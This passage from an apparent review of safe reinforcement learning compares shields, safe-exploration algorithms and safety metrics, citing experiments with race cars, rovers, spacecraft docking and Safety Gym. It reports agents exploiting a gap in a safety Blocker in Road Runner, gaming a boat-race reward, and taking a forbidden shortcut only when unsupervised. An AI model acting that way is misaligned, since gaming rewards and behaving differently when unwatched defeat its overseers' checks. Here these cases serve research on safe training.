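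Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the limit on expected cost. They also prove that the total return lost to learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, under standard conditions on how complex the dynamics are. The proofs require smooth dynamics with known bounds, a model whose uncertainty estimates contain the true dynamics, and a prior policy that, from every state, incurs no more expected cost than the best permitted policy. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates are not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics.

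SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training in all five simulated tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with different dynamics. It did at least as well as every other method that also met the limits. It also worked with camera images, and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded transitions. The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, whose controller chose an action 60 times per second and had to steer it to a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, SOOPER learned to earn about twice as much reward as the prior policy while satisfying the constraint throughout.

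The guarantee still concerns average cost. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on individual states to future work, along with agents that learn without resets.

### Enlarging the safe zone

For applications that allow no violations, Yang and colleagues calculate the largest feasible zone, where the agent can stay safe for every next state its uncertain model allows. By exploring this zone, the agent learns what happens inside it. Because the dynamics are continuous, this also rules out some possible next states outside the zone, so the zone can grow. The zone and the model improve each other until neither can improve further, which they call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

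They prove that the zone never shrinks, the uncertainty never grows, and the process ends after a finite number of rounds if there are finitely many states and actions. The final zone may still be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge could use. In three small control tasks, the algorithm had no violations. It found the entire zone for a mass moving along a line, 96% of it for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum.

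The agent's initial knowledge largely determined how far it could explore. In the task with the moving mass, the agent knew the exact dynamics in a small region around the resting point. When Yang and colleagues halved the radius of that region from 2 to 1, the agent ended with 0.4% of the zone instead of all of it. The algorithm also has to go through every state and action, so it is impractical for large tasks.

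*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies a similar idea to a planetary rover. The rover is given the outcome of each move and a few safe starting cells, but has no steepness data for the other cells. It is also given a Lipschitz constant, the most that steepness can change per unit of distance. Suppose the steepness limit is 0.55 and the Lipschitz constant is 0.08 per cell. If a cell is known to be no steeper than 0.45, its neighbours are safe because their steepness cannot exceed 0.53. Cells two steps away could reach 0.61, so the rover has to measure again before going there. It also enters a cell only if it can get back.

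On terrain data from Mars, the method caused no violations and an earlier method caused one. Its exploration phase took 0.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.7 for the earlier method. A difference of one violation on one map is weak evidence about which method is safer. Murali and colleagues also report that the method certified nearly three times as many states as safe, but their figure of 1,979 is more than the 1,600 cells in the grid they describe.

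### Removing the shield

A shield that works perfectly can keep the agent from learning about the danger. Suppose a shield at the fork replaces the short route with the long one without signalling this to the agent. The agent never falls in training, and it records a return of 0.656 whichever route it chooses, so it learns that the two choices are equally good. If the developers then remove the shield and the agent breaks the tie at random, it takes the short route half the time and falls in 5% of episodes. A penalty of −1 for each intervention would break the tie in favour of the long route. Saunders and colleagues and Wagener and colleagues both penalise blocked actions for this reason.

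Penalizing the agent for triggering the shield is not always enough to make it safe without the shield. In the runner task, Wagener and colleagues tried a simple rule that intervened based on the height predicted after the next action. There were no violations during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the shield. They think the rule left some states in which it blocked every action. An agent in such a state receives the penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action is safer. Reaching that state may also still be worthwhile, since a runner that has earned reward for many steps loses only 1 at the end. A shield that planned several steps ahead intervened while the agent still had a permitted alternative, and the resulting policies were consistently safe without it.

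Whether learning continues also matters, because in Pong the trained agent could do without the Blocker only once its policy was frozen. Saunders and colleagues measured how often this agent still attempted the catastrophe that the Blocker was preventing. While the agent kept learning, it did so about once in 83 episodes. When they stopped the learning, the rate fell to about once in 330, and when they also made the agent always choose its most probable action, it made no attempts. Removing the randomness without stopping the learning did not help. The learning agent was forgetting the danger, as in the experiments by Lipton and colleagues, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action rose at times to 0.3.

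Other systems keep their shields after training. Wendl and colleagues' results cover the learned policy combined with its prior, so they do not show how safe the policy would be alone. A developer who wants to deploy it without the prior would need to test it separately, for example with an ablation that removes the prior. Keeping the shield is often sensible, but Wagener and colleagues point out that some shields depend on resources available only in training, such as heavy computation at every step.

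### When the shield's model is wrong

Suppose one unit of the first control in the two-control machine really raises the temperature by 0.4 instead of 0.3. The corrected settings of 0.2 and 0.4 then produce a temperature of 0.92, not the 0.9 that the layer predicted. The smallest correction always ends on the predicted limit, so it leaves no room for error. If the designer sets the limit to 0.87, the layer chooses 0.11 and 0.37, and the true temperature is about 0.88. Magliano and colleagues saw the same kind of error in air hockey, where fast movements caused small violations because their model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

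A shield with a moderately wrong model can still be safe if it is cautious in other ways. Wagener and colleagues deliberately gave some shields biased models. Those shields still prevented most violations, and the policies trained with them were safe without a shield. Yang and colleagues note that a model can even exclude the true outcome without causing harm, as long as its worst case is at least as bad as what actually happens.

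But caution can also stop exploration almost completely. For the mass moving along a line, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. The agent explored the entire feasible zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but only 1% of it with 2.00. An assumed value below the true one would remove the safety guarantee, so Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it gradually. The designer then has to decide when to stop lowering it, using data only from the zone the agent has already explored.

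Margins are least reliable when the agent can profit from the shield's mistakes. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns an unskilled agent more points than playing the second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger, and let the Coyote kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without a Blocker. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A test on held-out examples would have given little warning of the original failure, because the mistake was rare until the agent learned to exploit it.

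## How safety is measured during training and after it

The Road Runner agent would have looked much safer in a test just before it found the gap in its Blocker than in one soon afterwards. Any claim that an agent is safe therefore depends on what the researchers counted, over which period and under which conditions.

### Three runs with the same total cost

The most common measure is the final expected cost, J_c. Researchers estimate it by running the finished policy for a number of episodes and averaging the total cost per episode. It describes safety in deployment and does not count unsafe behavior during training.

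Suppose three agents each train for ten episodes of 100 steps, with a limit d of 10 unsafe steps per episode. Their costs in successive episodes are:

- early run: 50, 30, 10, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
- steady run: 10 in every episode
- swinging run: 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0

| Measure | Early | Steady | Swinging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of the last episode | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total cost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
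| Cost per step (cost rate) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Average excess in those episodes | 30 | – | 10 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last episode doesn't distinguish the early run from the swinging one. If the swinging run had stopped one episode sooner, its final cost would have been 20 instead of 0.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of training episodes whose cost C exceeds the limit, together with the average excess in the N episodes that do:

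magnitude = (1/N) Σ max(0, C − d)

The magnitude, which averages the excess over violating episodes only, is misleading on its own because it can rise when an agent becomes safer. If one episode exceeds the limit by 30 and nine exceed it by 1, the magnitude is 3.9. If the agent then eliminates the nine mild violations, the magnitude rises to 30.

*CRAX* combines frequency and size in one figure, the cumulative violation. It adds up the cost above the limit over a training run of length T and divides by the limit and the length:

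(1 / dT) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

A value of 0.6 means that cost above the limit averaged 60% of the limit over training. The steady run scores 0 because none of its episodes exceeded the limit, even though its agent took as many unsafe steps as the agents in the other runs.

Some measures deliberately leave out part of training. *CSPO* (2026) counts violations only after the first 30% of the training budget. Under that rule, the early run has no violations, while the swinging run exceeds its limit in three of the seven remaining episodes. *CSPO* also measures how long an agent takes to get back under the limit. If we treat each episode as one training epoch, the early run takes two epochs to recover and the swinging run takes one each time, so the agent that keeps breaking its limit appears to recover faster.

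*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without violating any constraint. This safe goal count is higher when an agent learns both quickly and safely. A few extreme episodes cannot distort it, but for the same reason it does not show how bad those episodes were. An agent with 100 safe arrivals and no crashes has the same count as one with 100 safe arrivals and 900 crashes. Researchers can distinguish the two by also reporting the number of attempts.

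### The case for cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring training safety by the cost rate, ρ_c (total training cost divided by the number of steps), a choice they call "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and that dividing by steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. They also argue that equal sums of cost usually represent equal amounts of risk, so a measure should include costs below the limit. By that argument, the steady run is no safer for having spread its 100 unsafe steps evenly.

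The cost rate also has a simple relation to the cost limit. Multiplying it by the average episode length T_ep gives the average cost per training episode, so that average is within the limit if

ρ_c T_ep ≤ d

Safety Gym episodes have 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so the cost rate must be at most 0.025 per step. In the three invented runs, a cost rate of 0.1 over 100-step episodes gives an average cost of 10 per episode, which just meets the limit. The early run therefore passes even though its first episode had a cost of five times the limit.

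Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, though it is clearly less desirable. One practical reason is that developers may freeze the policy when its cost is at a peak. They also note that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour at the start. If the early run continued for twenty more episodes at zero cost, its cost rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.033, but the agent would still have taken 100 unsafe steps.

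Delay can lower the cost rate too. An agent on the short route of the two-route example falls an average of 0.1 times in 2 steps, a cost rate of 0.05. If it first waited at the fork for 2 steps, its cost rate would be 0.025, but it would fall just as often per trip. Multiplying the cost rate by T_ep corrects for this, since 0.025 × 4 is still 0.1.

Ray and colleagues want any measure of training safety to cover all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate tests. Many researchers instead pause training at intervals to test the current policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, estimates the expected cost from separate evaluation runs at each training episode. These runs are a good way to check whether each policy meets an expected-cost limit, but they don't measure the harm done during training.

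### Long runs of unsafe steps

None of these measures distinguishes ten brief violations from one that lasts ten steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, m, by the episode's length, l. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, and average over batches:

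EMCC = E[ max (m / l) ]

In the steady run, ten unsafe steps in a row give a value of 0.1, while ten isolated ones give 0.01. Eckel and colleagues argue that long violations do more harm and teach the agent less, because brief contact with the edge of an unsafe region shows where the boundary is. They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches.

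Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on a task called Circle2D, where an agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest level, CPO had the same cost rate, 0.11, as WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, and they conclude that CPO explored more safely. CPO's final policy was less safe, with an average cost of 8.28 against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's was 0.01.

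A low EMCC can also come from an agent that has stopped exploring. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training on three of the four levels because it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden region, with a final cost of about 9. Eckel and colleagues point out that this is visible in the cost curve, so readers need both measures.

Comparisons between algorithms are also biased because CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch in these experiments, while the other three algorithms collected one. The maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher than the value from one, even if the agents behave identically. Suppose that one episode in 100 has an unsafe run lasting half its length and the rest are safe. The average over the worst 10% of batches is then about 0.48 with ten episodes per batch and 0.05 with one. The bias raises CPO's value relative to WCSAC's,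 so it cannot explain why CPO's value is lower. All the results are averages over only three training runs with different random seeds.

Dividing by episode length is meant to help where accidents end episodes early. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop below a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs per episode than a method with a barrier penalty during the first third of training, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC for that period was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. A cost rate for the same period would also have corrected for the short episodes. Over all of training, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was much lower, at 0.17 compared with 0.73.

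EMCC is badly suited to sudden accidents. A fall on the second step of the short route counts as 1/2, but the same fall at the end of a five-step route would count as 1/5. A fatal one-step collision in a 1,000-step episode would count as 0.001, less than a harmless scrape that lasts two steps.

### A standard the agent never sees

A cost measure can detect only the harms included in it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the agent's reward leaves something out. Each of its small grid tasks has a reward function and a performance function that the agent never observes. The performance function scores how well the agent did what its designers wanted, including how safely it acted.

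In one task, an agent is meant to sail a boat clockwise around a track. It receives a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden function counts laps. The two agents tested, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to move back and forth over an arrow instead of completing the race. Leike and colleagues attribute this to a reward that is not potential-based, the same fault that made the bicycle agent ride in circles.

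Another task tests whether agents behave differently when supervised. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent, but the hidden function subtracts the 30 points in both cases. Both agents learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, so testing them only with the supervisor present would not have revealed the problem.

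In the safe-exploration task, the two functions are identical. The agent is a robot that has to cross an island to reach a goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The agent also receives its current distance from the water and should keep that distance above zero, even while learning. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a mechanism for treating the distance as a constraint, so both ignored it.

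This failure could not show up in the hidden function's final score, because the finished policies did what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues had to plot separately how often the agent entered the water. A hidden function helps detect a wrong objective, but measuring safety during training still requires counting accidents.

The performance function also combines task success with safety. An agent that does nothing is safe in these tasks, but it may score lower than one that reaches the goal dangerously. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is unsafe.

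### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the "rule of three" is approximately −ln 0.05. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 but warns that a count of zero does not show that a treatment is harmless.

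A thousand episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A delivery robot with that rate would have about 30 accidents in 10,000 trips. To show that accidents happen less than once in a million trips, a developer would need about three million trips without one.

A success rate is weaker evidence of safety when it comes from fewer tests. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares a controller that lands safely in 10 out of 10 tests with one that does so in 200 out of 200. At 95% confidence, the first controller's failure rate could be as high as 26%, compared with 1.5% for the second.

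Testers can choose another confidence level by replacing the 0.05 in the formula, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for early medical trials. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to trained policies and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% at 90% confidence. One failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes, and the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

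*CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding tests only while certification still looks achievable from the early results. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first good result has several chances to pass, so the bound has to account for the repeated checks.

The tests must also be independent. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, a thousand episodes from the same starting state only repeat one test. Varying the starting state, the layout and the disturbances makes the tests more informative, provided the variations resemble the conditions in which the policy will be used.

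Random testing takes many episodes to find rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a predictor on past data to estimate the chance of failure from each starting condition, so testers can focus on dangerous ones. If one start in 1,000 is close to a hazard and the agent fails from half of those, random testing finds a failure about once in 2,000 episodes, while testing only the dangerous starts finds one in every two. The tester then multiplies this 50% failure rate by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate of 0.05%. If the predictor overlooks a type of dangerous start, testing only the starts it rates as dangerous will miss those failures.

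### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses random sampling to estimate whether a system has a precisely stated property, such as "the robot reaches the goal without hitting a wall". For a trained agent, the neural network chooses each action and a simulator determines the result. The tester runs many episodes and records the share that satisfy the property.

A standard bound, due to Hoeffding, gives a sufficient number of episodes. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs at most

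n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 episodes. This number does not depend on how many states the environment has, but reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many episodes. The estimate applies to the simulator, so it does not account for hazards that the simulator leaves out.

*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) used this method to estimate how often agents survived in Safety Gymnasium. It also used the estimates during training to restart episodes from states where the current policy did much worse than the best earlier policy. This often raised the survival rate or reduced its variation, but the benefit depended on the robot, the task and the reward. Because this training method deliberately returns agents to risky states, it suits simulators better than physical robots.

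Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability from a formal model of the environment and the policy instead of estimating it from samples. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds such a model from every action the policy might take, whereas an earlier approach considered only the policy's most probable action.

The difference can change whether an agent is judged safe. If the two-route agent takes the long route with probability 0.51 and the short one with probability 0.49, its most probable action is always safe. Testing only that action gives a failure rate of 0, but the agent falls in 4.9% of episodes when it samples its actions. The rate of 0 is correct if the developers also deploy the agent without randomness.

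### Choices that change the verdict

A test should use the same version of the system that people will use. For example, testing the Pong agent with learning and randomness turned off would not show how it behaves if it keeps learning in use.

With shields, too, a system could have a perfect safety record while its backup controller chose nearly every action. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) proves that its safeguard works whatever the learned policy proposes. The proof doesn't show how good the policy is, so the paper separately measures how often the safeguard accepts the policy's proposals.

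Testing agents on new layouts can reveal failures that don't appear on the layouts they trained on. In another of Leike and colleagues' tasks, agents trained on a single map with a bridge across a lava lake, then were tested on maps where the bridge had moved by one cell. A successful crossing earns 50 points minus one per step. On the new maps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5, and the agents sometimes ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Safety Gym varies its layouts, but its designers did not reserve a separate set for testing.

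The number of training runs matters as well as the number of test episodes, because the same algorithm can produce a safe policy from one seed and a dangerous one from another. In the *CRAX* experiments, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they did with 20 seeds.

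Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds but discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C sometimes became unstable. This makes typical performance easier to see, but it is a poor way to assess safety. If one run in five produced a dangerous policy, discarding the worst quarter could remove all the dangerous runs.

Selecting the best checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from some point in training, causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 50 separate episodes each, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 8%. Each has only a 1.5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 27%. If the developer selects that checkpoint and applies the rule of three, they will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is at most 6%. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026)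 states that its bound holds only if nobody used the test scenarios to design or adapt the controller.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested the final version of each of three Safety Gymnasium controllers on 256 seeds, which were fixed in advance and checked to confirm that none had appeared in development. An earlier test, which defined success differently, had failed to certify a success rate of 50%. The researchers then used a pilot with 16 other seeds to choose a new definition, and the controllers passed. The final result is valid for the new definition because the test seeds were fresh, but it does not apply to the old one.

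Finally, a count of events depends on what counts as one event. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) classifies an episode as a violation if it incurs any safety penalty, so a robot that brushes against an obstacle once has the same record as one that drives into people throughout the episode. Weighting accidents by severity would separate them, but someone would have to decide how many scrapes equal one injury. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each type of hazard, so a designer can set a limit for each without deciding how they compare. Ray and colleagues, however, combined all the hazards into a single cost with a single limit in their experiments.

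## Separating learning speed from safety in deployment

Learning speed would be a convenient proxy for safety because it is much easier to measure than the frequency of rare accidents. An agent that learns in fewer attempts has fewer chances to crash. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Alex Ray repeated a joke that current methods teach an agent to avoid walls by letting it crash into them millions of times. Ray thought that gains in sample efficiency, the amount an agent learns from a given amount of experience, are for the moment "probably also safe exploration gains". Ray added that researchers might at some point have to let agents learn other things more slowly so that they learn about safety faster.

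### The arithmetic of faster learning

Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 episodes. It falls in 30% of episodes while exploring and in 10% once it has learned the task, like the short-route policy in the two-route example. If learning takes 400 episodes, the agent falls 120 times while exploring and 60 times afterwards. If a shaping reward shortens learning to 100 episodes, it falls 30 times while exploring and 90 times afterwards, so the total drops from 180 to 120.

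The same speed-up has the opposite effect on a cautious agent that falls in only 2% of episodes while exploring.

| Fall rate while exploring | Total falls if learning takes 400 episodes | Total falls if learning takes 100 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% | 180 | 120 |
| 2% | 68 | 92 |

In general, an agent that runs for N episodes and explores for the first T of them has

falls = Nf + T(e − f)

where e is its fall rate while exploring and f is the fall rate of its finished policy. Faster learning makes T smaller, which prevents falls only if e is greater than f. A low potential on the short route, as in the earlier example of shaping, makes e smaller than f, because the agent is slow to discover that this route pays better.

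A shaping reward can change e as well as T, for instance by drawing the agent towards a hazard near the goal. If exploration was already dangerous, a fourfold speed-up can offset a large increase in e. In the table's first row, the fall rate while exploring would have to triple to 90% before the total returned to 180. In the second row, the faster agent would fall more times even if it never fell while exploring, because it would still fall 90 times afterwards, compared with 68 times in total for the slower agent.

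The answer also depends on when developers stop counting falls. If they end training as soon as the agent has learned the task, the faster agent falls 30 times in training instead of 120, or 2 times instead of 8. The training logs leave out all later falls, because those happen in deployment.

In every case in the table, the finished policy falls in 10% of episodes in deployment. Over 100,000 episodes, that is about 10,000 falls, so the 60 falls that faster learning prevented hardly affect the total. Lowering f by one percentage point would prevent 1,000. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, calls the two problems "learning safety" and "learning safely", and considers learning safely harder because reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Faster learning can help with learning safely, but it lowers f only if it also changes the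 final policy.

### Penalties and shields in a docking task

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to compare a danger penalty with a shield, which they call run-time assurance. They conclude that reward shaping, by which they mean the penalty, is generally more important for training than safe exploration. All their docking agents received the same dense reward for approaching the target, so the study does not test whether rewarding progress makes agents safer.

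In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. It must also obey a speed limit that drops as it approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Docking earns 1, a crash subtracts 1, and every metre of progress earns 0.0125. This reward does not discourage speeding as long as the spacecraft slows down in time to dock. An added penalty subtracts at least 0.1 for every step above the limit.

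The table shows results for the two-dimensional version of the task. Each row covers ten agents, all trained with PPO. The shield switched control to a backup controller whenever the spacecraft was about to leave a set of states the designers had defined as safe. After training, Hamilton and colleagues froze each policy and tested it 100 times without the shield.

| Training condition | Successful dockings | Steps above the speed limit per episode | Steps per episode |
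|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| Shield only | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Penalty only | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Shield and penalty | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |

The penalty reduced speeding by a factor of more than 100, with or without a shield. The shield alone, which was meant to protect agents during training, improved their performance but left their frozen policies unsafe. Agents trained with only the shield docked far more often than those trained with neither shield nor penalty, but they broke the speed limit on two-thirds of their steps, compared with half for the others.

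The effect on speeding is more certain than some of the differences in docking. The study includes eight groups of PPO agents trained with the penalty and no shield, four in two dimensions and four in three, and all eight averaged between 0.9 and 1.3 steps above the speed limit. But the docking rates of the four two-dimensional groups ranged from 68% to 93%. The shield appeared to raise the docking rate of penalised agents from 68% to 89%, which is within that range and could be chance.

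Combining a shield with a penalty was much less reliable than the table suggests. Hamilton and colleagues tried four kinds of shield, and with the other three, penalised PPO agents in the two-dimensional task broke the limit on about 150 steps per episode once the shield was removed. One likely reason is that the penalty was only 0.001 per intervention. With a shield that makes the smallest possible correction, agents triggered about 199 interventions per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.2, much less than the reward for docking.

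Hamilton and colleagues prefer the shield in the table because it waits until the last moment to intervene, which gives the agent more freedom to explore and more varied data to learn from. However, the test scores suggest that the penalised agents may have learned to obey the speed limit partly because this shield failed to enforce it. With the shield switched on, agents trained without the penalty docked in 85% of tests but had an average score of −22.5. The shield's interventions account for only about −0.24 of this, so most of it must come from speeding that the shield failed to prevent. During training, the same weakness would have exposed penalised agents to the larger penalty of 0.1 per step. In the same task, another shield with a backup controller did prevent speeding, and the penalised agents became dependent on it.

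In another condition, the researchers recorded the shield's action instead of the agent's own, so that the agent would learn from what had actually happened. PPO agents trained this way never docked when tested without the shield. They broke the speed limit on nearly every step, and their episodes ended after about 18 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the shield with the penalty for training on real hardware, although the penalty alone gave the most consistent final policies. The good record of those policies does not show how often the agents broke the speed limit during training.

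### When safety and reward go together

Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pendulum, and neither the penalty nor the shield was necessary. The agent earned a reward of up to 5 per step for keeping the pendulum upright, and the episode ended if the pendulum tilted more than one radian, so earning a high reward already required staying safe. Agents trained with neither safeguard kept the pendulum within that limit for all 200 steps of every test.

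Such tasks are a special case. Safe policies are a subset of all policies, so the best safe policy cannot earn more reward than the best policy overall. It can earn as much, as with the pendulum, but many safety rules exist because somebody would gain by breaking them. The spacecraft's speed limit is one such rule, since flying faster brings the reward sooner.

The same benchmark can contain both kinds of rule. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. *RECREG* tested one rule that required the agent to surface only with a diver on board and never to run out of oxygen or be hit by an enemy. Following this rule is close to playing well, and an agent without a safety constraint rarely broke it. Another rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A player might score more by collecting several divers first, so an agent that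 learned to play well would be less likely to follow this rule.

Experimenters can also unintentionally align reward with safety. In a Safety Gymnasium task where a robot drives in a circle, Scherer ended the episode at the first violation, so an agent that crashed lost all the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. In the hardest version of the task, an ordinary learning algorithm with no penalty for crashing produced policies for the Point robot that survived practically every test. If the robot had been able to hit a wall and continue, the same reward would have given it much less reason to avoid walls.

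When safe behavior also earns more reward, a faster learner will usually have a safer policy after a given number of steps, because a half-trained agent is both bad at the task and dangerous. When safety and reward conflict, further training can make the policy more dangerous. For example, the four-legged robot in the circle task of Achiam and colleagues stayed within its cost limit until it learned to run. An experiment with only one of these kinds of task therefore cannot establish a general relation between learning speed and safety.

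### Fast learners and violations in CRAX

*CRAX* measures learning speed and training violations for the same agents. It measures speed as the average reward over training divided by the best final reward any constrained method achieved in that task. An agent that reached the best reward immediately and kept it would score 1, and one that climbed to it in a straight line from zero would score 0.5.

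P3O, which raises its penalty on costs while the agent exceeds the cost limit, learned fastest on average among four constrained methods tested on the easiest versions of eight tasks. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO and 0.48 for the version with the three-term controller of Stooke and colleagues. P3O also had the worst violations in five of the six tasks where any agent exceeded the limit. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stay below a set speed, P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the cost limit itself.

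P3O's final policies were also less reliable. Across all tasks and difficulty levels, P3O finished within the cost limit in 71% of cases, compared with 96% for the ordinary Lagrangian method. When it finished within the limit, it often achieved higher reward. It had the highest reward of any safe method in 8 of the 24 cases, compared with 2 for the Lagrangian method.

The methods differ in more than their learning speed, so these results do not show that fast learning caused the violations. An agent whose penalty starts low can pursue reward freely at first, which would make it both fast and unsafe. The two Lagrangian methods can be compared more closely because they learned at similar speeds on average. The three-term version had smaller violations in every task where either method had any. Training safety can therefore improve with little change in learning speed.

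A method can also avoid violations because it learns slowly. In the humanoid speed task, FOCOPS, which restricts how far the policy can change in one update, was the only one of the four methods to stay within the limit throughout training, but it barely learned to move. In three other tasks, including two where a robot has to reach goals or push a block, it learned the fastest of the four. A ranking by speed or by violations therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains.

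*CRAX* also shows that agents can learn better with the same safety method when a general PPO setting is changed. The study reduced the clipping range, which limits how much an update can change the probability of an action, from 0.3 to 0.1. In the block-pushing task, this raised the reward of P3O and both Lagrangian methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Across most of the settings tested, the final costs of the Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit. Better learning mainly increased reward rather than safety, as one would expect of agents that already met their limit.

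Learning a task before learning its safety limit can make the final policy less safe, but it can also correct excessive caution. In one set of experiments, an unconstrained agent trained on the hardest version of a task for half of the available steps, and its network became the starting point for a constrained agent. A robot arm trained this way to reach a target still exceeded its cost limit at the end with every method except FOCOPS. The same procedure helped in a walking task, because agents trained with the constraint from the start were too cautious and left much of their permitted cost unused.

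### Removing the progress reward

Unlike the earlier comparisons, Scherer's changes the intermediate rewards. It uses Safety Gymnasium's goal task, where a robot drives to one goal after another for up to 1,000 steps. Each episode ended at the first contact that counted as a violation. In the original version, the robot earned 1 for reaching each goal, plus a reward for moving closer to it. A second version also subtracted 2.5 for a crash. A third kept this penalty but removed the distance reward, and Scherer set the reward for reaching a goal to 1, 5 or 10. Scherer measured how often the trained policies survived a whole episode.

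With sparse rewards of 1 per goal, every algorithm had a negative average return on the harder of the two levels with hazards. Scherer warns that the high survival rates there are misleading, because the agents had not learned the task and mostly avoided crashes by doing nothing.

Simple arithmetic shows why doing nothing was attractive. Suppose each attempt to reach a goal ends either at the goal or in a crash, and ignore any later goals. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2.5, an attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 71% of the time. With a reward of 5 the threshold is 33%, and with a reward of 10 it is 20%. An untrained robot surrounded by 20 obstacles is unlikely to succeed 71% of the time. A distance reward would reward it for part of the journey even if it later crashed, giving it more reason to keep moving.

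Even with a reward of 5 per goal, survival rates alone are misleading because they don't account for how many goals an agent reaches. On the harder level, the Car robot crashed about 0.45 times per goal whether it was trained with ordinary PPO or with the version that restarts episodes from states where the agent has done badly. Yet it survived 85% of episodes with ordinary PPO and only 36% with the restarting version. The average returns were 1.30 and 5.58, respectively. Adding back the crash penalties and dividing by 5 gives about 0.34 and 1.4 goals per episode.

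This agreement is rough, since the test allowed errors of up to 1 in the return and 10 percentage points in the survival rate, and Scherer trained each agent only once in this task. But it shows how a large difference in survival can come entirely from one agent doing less. Either robot would have crashed about 45 times while making 100 deliveries, but the less active one would have crashed less often per hour.

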